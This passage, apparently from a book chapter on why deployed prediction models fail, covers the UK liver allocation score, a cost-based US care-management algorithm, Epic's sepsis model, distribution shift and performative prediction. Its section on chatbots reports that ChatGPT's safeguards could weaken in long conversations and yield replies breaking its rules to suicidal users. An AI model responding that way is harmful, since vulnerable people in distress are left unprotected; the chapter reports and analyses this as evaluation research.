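The score also had an error in predicting the target itself. All else being equal, it predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival means less need and a lower score. In its first three years, excluding a suspension during the Covid pandemic, the scheme rarely allocated livers to people with cancer.

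The models were regressions, so anyone with the documents could read their weights. Researchers have caught this kind of error before in a model with readable weights. A pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of complications because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they did well, and the researchers noticed before anyone used it. The liver score's error was harder to spot because the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so there was no single weight for "has cancer" to inspect. The waiting-list model for patients with cancer used 660 registrations, and the one for patients without cancer used 3,859.

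Two made-up formulas show how every weight can look right while the result is wrong. The first predicts that a patient without cancer will survive 700 days, minus 20 for each point of liver damage. The second predicts that a patient with cancer will survive 1,000 days, minus 20 for each point of liver damage and 30 for each centimetre of tumour. The weights look right because more liver damage and a larger tumour both reduce predicted survival. But a patient with ten points of damage gets 500 days from the first formula, and the same patient with a three-centimetre tumour gets 710 from the second. The error is in the starting values, which come from two different groups of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Anyone would find the error immediately by running the same patient through both models, but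 they would have to think of doing so.

Years earlier, the patient group had pointed out the effect of the five-year limit, but the scheme's managers acted on the cancer fault first. Monitors could find that fault by counting offers to people with one diagnosis. The committee monitoring the scheme raised concern about how few offers cancer patients were getting, and in November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers agreed to review these patients' access to transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that statisticians got "unexpected results" when they refitted the models. Their search for the cause led them to examine which year of registration the models used as a baseline. The corrected score came into use in October 2022, nearly three years after the advisers agreed to the review, but the revision left the five-year limit unchanged.

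### The case for the score

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared national records from before the scheme's launch with those from its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Allen worked with the advisory group that designed the scheme, but a group of patient charities critical of the score also accepts that fewer people have died waiting.

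Later figures are more mixed. Before the launch, 10 to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The pandemic and changes in the list make the years hard to compare. National sharing also began on the same day as the score and helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. In the simulation, ranking by need alone prevented just as many deaths as the benefit score, so the fall in deaths supports ranking by need at least as much as it supports the score.

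In *The Lancet* in 2023, four transplant doctors from Leeds and London replied to critics of the scheme's treatment of cancer patients (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*). According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the doctors argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, a low score for such a patient can be medically right, but that doesn't justify a model that predicts a longer life for a patient with a tumour than for an otherwise identical patient without one. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, answered for the critics in the same issue. The critics had favoured going back to a simpler severity score such as MELD, which, according to another published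 letter, has its own problems with cancer patients.

Putting older patients first can also be justified on principle when they are closer to death. *Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of transplants for liver cancer, describes urgency as the most widely accepted rule for allocating livers and the best one for reducing deaths on the waiting list. A patient who can wait may still get the next liver if this one goes to someone who would die before then.

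We can test this argument on the invented patients by assuming that each has the same chance every year of another suitable liver becoming available, and that a later transplant gives as long a life as an early one. If the yearly chance is 50%, treating the 65-year-old first yields an average of 43 years of life between them, against 41.5 for treating the 30-year-old first, because the 30-year-old can wait three years and has a seven in eight chance of getting another liver in that time. If the yearly chance is 30%, the averages are 36 and 39.3, and the younger patient should go first. Ranking by urgency can therefore produce more years of life than ranking by each patient's own gain, provided livers arrive often enough.

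The case for prioritising urgent patients depends on those who wait eventually getting a transplant, and a fall in total deaths can't show whether they do. In each year since the launch, between 59 and 74% of adults joining the list have had a transplant within a year, which seems to support prioritising urgency, but this figure is an average over all patients. A younger patient's chance is lower if new, more urgent patients keep joining the list above them, and if Trivedi is right, it may be close to zero until they are nearly dying.

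### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in 2024 and collected patients' views in spring 2025. Seven patient organisations gave a joint response in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for the scheme to give more weight to survival beyond five years, now that longer records exist, and to take quality of life into account. They also asked for the weight given to age to be reconsidered. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, described the wait as existing rather than living.

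The review committee's draft recommendations came out that September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response by a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, describes the main ones. On age, the reviewers recommended that a revised scheme should not use it "as an unadjusted variable". They also wanted:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and further medical factors added to the severity scale;
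- extra points for patients with certain diagnoses whom the general formula serves badly;
- an appeals process, and a public tool for calculating scores;
- a simpler scoring system that staff can change quickly.

On the last item, the draft acknowledged that changes the scheme's advisers had agreed on had still not been made, some of them after more than five years.

These proposals would change what the score is meant to measure as well as the formula. A score based on need would no longer have to predict years gained. Removing age would probably eliminate most of the disadvantage that the Edinburgh researchers found, because their older and younger patients were equally ill. But it would also give a 30-year-old no credit for the extra decades they could gain. Narayanan and colleagues dislike dropping age partly for this reason, although they concede that it is easier to defend to the public.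 The alternatives they list are to collect longer and better data, or to keep the score and constrain it so that the ages of recipients match a balance society has chosen.

Work on the recommendations had barely begun at the start of 2026. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe, a liver specialist, was one of the critics who had written to *The Lancet*. The rules in force at the time, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), still ranked patients by the benefit score, which used age as an input, more than ten years after the patient group's warning.

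### When cost stood in for illness

The same kind of mismatch occurred in an American system that did not take race into account but still treated Black patients worse. Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

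Researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital for 2013 to 2015. The product used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, although the intended quantity was the need for care. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the middle of the range.

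The model predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a developer who checked calibration separately for each race would have found little wrong. Obermeyer's team also had the patients' diagnoses and test results, which showed that at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The model scored Black patients lower than equally sick white patients because it correctly predicted that they would cost less. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a gap the researchers attributed to poorer access to care and unequal treatment by doctors.

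To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly swapped the healthiest white patient above the cut-off with the sickest Black patient below it, as long as the Black patient was sicker. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used full knowledge of who was ill, so a model that has to predict illness in advance would raise the share by less. The team also trained their own models on the same records, changing only the target. The top group was 14% Black when the models predicted cost and 27% Black when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

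The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The change altered only what the system predicted and used existing patient data.

These figures describe patients from more than ten years ago and a version of the product that predates the repair. The 84% comes from a trial calculation, not from hospitals using the new version. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of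 discrimination from them. The general ban covers a model like the one Obermeyer's team studied, but the duty to identify tools is based on their inputs. That model had no input for race, so a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would have missed its racial bias.

The British scheme's public material also emphasized the list of donor and patient characteristics, as Narayanan and colleagues note, though the quantity being predicted often matters more for fairness.

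### Is prediction the wrong basis for such decisions?

Wang and three people who later worked on the liver essay made a broader argument in *Against Predictive Optimization*, the 2023 paper that supplied the example of the college and its grade averages. They call it "predictive optimization" when an institution makes decisions about individuals using a machine-learned rule that predicts a future outcome. They identify seven recurring flaws in this practice, including a mismatch between the target and the intended quantity, data that no longer match the people being judged, the limits of predicting anyone's future, and the difficulty of contesting a decision. Because the flaws recur, they want developers to justify each system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

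Scarce organs have to go to somebody. The reader who commented on the liver essay objected that the older British severity score was also a statistical rule, and that criticising every rule leaves no way to choose. Narayanan and colleagues largely accept this for livers, because thousands of patients have a reasonable claim, decisions can't wait, and doctors can predict survival better than courts can predict crime. Their essay therefore criticises how the score works but does not call for an end to scoring. The argument against prediction is stronger where an institution has a real alternative, such as judging people on what they have already done.

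Another objection is that people use poor stand-ins too. A surgeon choosing between two patients also has to guess who will benefit, and may never say what "benefit" means. A published formula at least lets outsiders see the choice. The patient group could criticise the five-year limit in 2015 because the developers had written it down. But a formula also makes a disputed choice look technical. Trivedi's patients thought it unfair that people born with liver disease should wait behind people who had damaged their livers by drinking. Under the scheme, the cause of an illness matters only if it affects survival. Follow-up data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the intended quantity should be.

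Wider consultation can reveal such disagreements before launch, but it can also delay improvements. Narayanan and colleagues recommend *Voices in the Code*, a book about the American system for matching kidneys to patients. Public participation uncovered flaws in that system that the developers had missed. The process took ten years, and a far worse system stayed in use until it ended.

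## Test results that do not hold in other places, times and groups

The liver score had the wrong target, so it would have misranked patients in any country that used it. A model with a sensible target can still score well in its developers' tests and then do badly elsewhere, because the people it is used on differ from the people in the test. They may differ between hospitals, between years, or between groups of patients in the same hospital. In the last case, the developers may have included the group for which the model does badly in their test but reported only an average across all patients.

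### Three ways the data can change

Let *x* stand for a patient's inputs, such as age, temperature and blood tests, and *y* for the outcome. P(*x*) then describes the mix of patients, P(*y*) how common the outcome is, and P(*y* given *x*) the chance of the outcome for a patient with particular inputs. Researchers have named many types of distribution shift, which Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, reduce to three:

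| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | A hospital starts to admit older patients |
| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | Flu becomes more common in winter |
| Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*) | A new treatment changes how patients with the same test results fare |

The Covid pandemic suddenly changed the inputs to a widely used sepsis model. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first Covid case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker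 on average. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures whether the alerts got worse.

In a label shift, ill patients look the same as before and so do healthy ones, but their ratio changes. Because AUROC only compares ill patients with healthy ones, a pure label shift leaves it unchanged. The predicted probabilities do go wrong, and a hospital that knows the new rate of illness can correct them:

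new odds = old odds × (odds of illness here ÷ odds of illness in the original data)

Suppose a model trained in a population where 5% of patients were ill estimates one patient's risk at 20%. In a hospital where only 1% are ill, the same patient's risk is about 4.6%.

Concept shift is harder to repair. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as an example. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier to patients with a high fever, fewer of them will develop sepsis, and a model trained on the old records will overestimate their risk. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives changes in diagnostic criteria as another example, and calls concept shift the most severe kind of shift because the rule the model learned no longer holds.

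The three kinds of shift often occur together. Covid plausibly changed who was in hospital, how many of them developed sepsis and what a given fever meant, all within a month. *A Causal Framework* describes such combinations as more common than not in healthcare, and warns that a correction designed for one kind of shift won't fix a mixture. A model can also cause a shift by changing how staff treat patients.

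Hospitals can spot a change in the inputs within days, but to spot the other two kinds of change they need to know which patients turned out to be ill. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

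### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three people who die in an American hospital have it, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to be warned of it early. Epic, whose records software many hospitals already used, released a warning model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, dating from 2013 to 2015 according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

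Epic gave customers an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83. In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. The model reached the alert threshold in 6,971 and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

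| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552) and specificity was 83%. Positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study in a statement to Jercich for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. The threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but caused the model to miss even more cases. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of 6 can't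 explain the fall to 0.63.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a better measure of the model's value than the 843, because an alert adds little when the doctor already knows about the illness. That is one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and what other work staff give up to do it.

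### What counted as sepsis, and when it began

Epic and the Michigan team had also tested the model against different outcomes. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and the resulting definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

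A later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts in a silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff. The same predictions for the same patients had a different AUROC under each of three standard definitions of sepsis: 0.94 for one based on Medicare's rules, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, and 0.85 for the CDC's. Dutta and colleagues also mention a separate study of the first version that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Much of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results may therefore come from how each defined sepsis.

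The timing of the scores mattered even more. Doctors often suspect sepsis and start to act before the patient meets any formal definition. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 2:00, the order raises the model's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the definition at 5:00. A standard test counts this as nearly three hours' warning, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input.

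Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They looked for four signs that staff had begun to act: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then took each patient's highest score up to three different points:

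| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, Epic's model did no better than guessing. Its performance fell partly because less is known about a patient early in a stay. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. The simple model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of the fall came from losing the traces of what clinicians had done. The simple model is only a rough comparison, and all the data come from one medical centre. But even if limited information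 caused the whole fall, Epic's model gave Michigan's doctors almost no help when they needed a warning.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A model that ranks patients poorly can still do some good if its alerts remind staff to think of sepsis, but the benefit would then come from the reminder, which a much cheaper system might also provide.

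### Other hospitals

Differences in definition and timing don't fully explain why results vary. One study applied the first version to more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in a single network between 2020 and 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures the study team supplied for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Since one team assessed all nine hospitals, the spread must come largely from the hospitals and their patients.

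Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROC had sepsis in 12% of cases, and the two with the highest had it in 4 to 5%. A higher rate of sepsis can't lower AUROC by itself. The researchers attribute the worse results to the difficulty of telling sepsis apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

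The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters at two county departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

### The position in 2026

Patel and colleagues combined the external tests of all Epic's prediction tools, covering 22 studies and 34 sites. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. The tools for predicting readmission and death within a year also fell short of the company's figures. But bought-in models don't always fall short. The tool for spotting patients who are about to deteriorate scored 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

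The variation between sites matters more than the pooled sepsis figure of 0.65. That figure comes from three studies, two of which examined Michigan patients from overlapping periods. Chance explains very little of the variation, so a hospital can't use 0.65 to predict its own result.

Epic had meanwhile replaced the model. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a large collection of decision trees and lets each hospital retrain it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, and ran the old version silently alongside it:

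| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when catching 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The new version was better at every site and seems to depend much less on clinicians acting first. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores up to the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found no general drop in AUROC before treatment, although on the Sepsis-3 definition it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

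False alarms remained common. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have had to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each correct one. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. The study left out the 30% of Michigan sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour and had no count.

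The same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on whether researchers evaluate it once per hospitalization or hour by hour. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86 with one score per hospitalization, which is the usual method. It was 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method takes a septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The researchers then simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, which is to silence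 them for eight hours after each one. AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Retraining may help, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 from a retrained version over the same eight-hour window.

In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned its first-generation models, that its current sepsis model has local retraining built in, and that it already advises customers to test models locally. The first point is correct, and the four-system study supports the second. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

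The definition of sepsis is still a problem for version 2, which Epic trained on Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues found a median warning of 3.4 hours before that point. The cases differ, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted, but a model can warn before a patient meets Sepsis-3 and still be later than when a doctor would have started treatment.

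These studies of Epic's model measure missed cases and the burden of alerts, so they don't show that it caused any deaths. A patient whom the model misses may still get prompt treatment if a nurse notices the signs of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues say that their study wasn't designed to measure effects on mortality. False alarms could plausibly do harm by leading to needless antibiotics or by leading staff to ignore alerts, but the studies didn't count such harm. Some evidence suggests that alert systems help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of alert systems in general, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used one. One before-and-after study of the first version of Epic's model reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues distrust that result because a hospital that looks harder for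 sepsis will find milder cases, which makes the average patient more likely to survive.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

A developer can't always tell from test results which model to choose, even when they know exactly which patients it will be used on. Training often produces many models that fit the records equally well for different reasons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly from Google, named this problem underspecification in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

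One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early days, infections grow at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose the data show growth of 0.2 a day. An infection rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 fit perfectly, but so do rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and no amount of early case data can distinguish the two pairs. Yet in the standard textbook model, the first pair eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 58%, because the eventual total depends on the ratio of the two rates (3 against 1.5), not their difference.

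The team then looked for the same thing in real systems. They trained an image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The 50 versions were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs that the researchers had pixelated. Similarly, versions of a model that detects eye disease from retinal scans were about equally accurate on scans from familiar cameras but differed more on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who had trained only one version could not have known from the ordinary test results whether it would do better or worse than other versions on the unfamiliar images.

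Kamran and colleagues' comparison shows the same pattern, although its two models also had different inputs. On predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, Epic's model scored 0.62 and the simple model 0.60. A hospital choosing on that test would have seen little difference and might have preferred Epic's. On predictions made before treatment, the simple model did better, scoring 0.51 to Epic's 0.47.

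Researchers can stress-test models that scored equally well by deliberately changing the conditions and checking which ones still work. This takes little effort once someone has thought of the right condition to change. Researchers can also restrict a model to inputs whose link with the outcome should be stable across hospitals, as *A Causal Framework* recommends. This usually excludes inputs that improve the score where the model was developed. For example, antibiotic orders raised Epic's test results, so a developer judged on those results had an incentive to keep them as an input.

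### Groups hidden in an average

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration that a model's overall test result may not hold for subgroups. One model, which detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, had an overall AUROC of 0.87. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, and most of the X-rays with the condition showed one. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model worked best on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. The dataset's label was only "collapsed lung", so nobody could see this difference until a radiologist went back through the images and marked the drains.

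Poor performance on a small group is easy to miss because it barely changes the average. Suppose a system catches 70% of septic patients with weakened immune systems, who make up 5% of cases, and 90% of all other septic patients. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%. This is only one percentage point lower than if it caught 90% of both groups, even though it is three times as likely to miss patients with weakened immune systems (30% versus 10%).

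Statisticians can estimate how many cases a test needs to reveal such a gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is *q* and not *p*, at the usual 5% level of significance, evaluators need roughly

*n* = [ (1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*p* − *q*) ]²

cases. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, *n* is 24. Those 24 must be septic patients with weakened immune systems, though, and if 5% of all patients develop sepsis, finding 24 takes a much larger study:

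| What evaluators check | Cases needed in that check | Septic patients in the study | All patients in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group, if its true sensitivity is 70% | 24 | 480 | 9,600 |
| The group, if its true sensitivity is 80% | 86 | 1,720 | 34,400 |
| The overall average, 89% against 90% | about 7,200 | about 7,200 | about 145,000 |

Evaluators who know which group to examine can find the larger failure with fewer than 10,000 patients. Those who watch only the average need fifteen times as many, and would learn only that something was slightly off. Halving the gap more than triples the number of cases needed. Checking many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 unrelated groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest correction is a stricter standard of proof for each group, which raises the number of cases needed from 24 to 42.

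Dutta and colleagues reported an overall AUROC of 0.89 for version 2 of Epic's model on the Sepsis-3 definition, but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. That group included 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases, so the model was markedly weaker for about three-quarters of the people it was meant to find. The overall AUROC could still be high because it is an average over all pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. Based on the study's counts, about 52% of these pairs set an admitted patient with sepsis against someone without it whom the emergency department had not admitted, and those two are easy to tell apart. Only 15% of the pairs compared two admitted patients, which is the comparison a ward nurse has to make.

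Age had a similar effect in Boston. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the hospitalizations that Tuttle and colleagues studied and just over half of the sepsis cases. The model's AUROC was 0.75 for these patients, against 0.86 overall. For patients under 34 it was 0.87, but at the standard threshold the model caught only 35% of their sepsis cases, because it gave nearly all young patients low scores even though it ranked them well by risk. That group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, still well below the 62% for all patients.

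Tuttle and colleagues found similar performance across racial groups, and the four-system study found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently affected the model's performance. Hospital records already label these groups. Differences between wards get less attention, and they can be large. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of a single hospital, 95% of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Part of that gap may reflect how many patients each service had, since small samples yield fewer significant results. Only lactate had a consistent link in all nine services. Machine learning models held up better across the services than fixed scoring rules did, despite being more complex.

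Averages over job vacancies can hide unequal treatment of applicants for particular jobs in the same way.

### Chatbots in long conversations

The way people use a chatbot can also drift away from its test conditions, even when the users stay the same. Developers have often tested safety with a single question or a short exchange, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several months. Those tests barely covered such long conversations.

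In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, OpenAI wrote, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke the company's rules. The day the statement appeared, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his long conversations with the chatbot. The company denies that it caused his death.

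Longer conversations carry more risk even if a model's safeguards don't weaken. Suppose each reply to a person in distress has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. In a test of five replies, the chance of seeing a dangerous one is about 0.5%. Over 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one is 63%. In OpenAI's account, the chance per reply also rises as the conversation goes on. A test made of short exchanges can't detect that rise, however many exchanges it includes.

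Long conversations also appear to make models worse at ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess too early and then stick to the guess. The experiment tested tasks such as coding and arithmetic, so it makes a similar weakness in safety behaviour more plausible but doesn't measure it.

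In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people, but they are too small a share of users to have much effect on an average satisfaction score. The company also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Choosing hard cases makes this a better test than a random sample of chats, but nobody can calculate from the failure rate how many people were harmed. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and a result for one model doesn't carry over to its successors. The 2025 figures show that developers can test long conversations, but they don't show that the safeguards in a model used in 2026 hold in such conversations.

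## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Most of the data shifts described so far had causes outside the model, such as a pandemic or a new treatment protocol. A model can also shift the data, because people act on its predictions. A navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road soon makes that road slow. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples in a survey of the field, which it dates from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

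### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Write θ for a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data from D. There are then two ways in which a model can be the best available:

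- θ is performatively stable if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)). Nothing beats it on the data that it produces itself.
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)). Here each model faces the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for a group of borrowers and uses it to set their interest rate. If the bank predicts 0%, the interest rate is low and 10% of the borrowers default. Each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual default rate by half a percentage point.

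| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

The prediction of 20% is stable, because a bank that refits its model on the resulting data gets 20% again. The optimal prediction is 0%. It understates the default rate, but it has the lowest average error because so few borrowers default when the bank predicts 0%.

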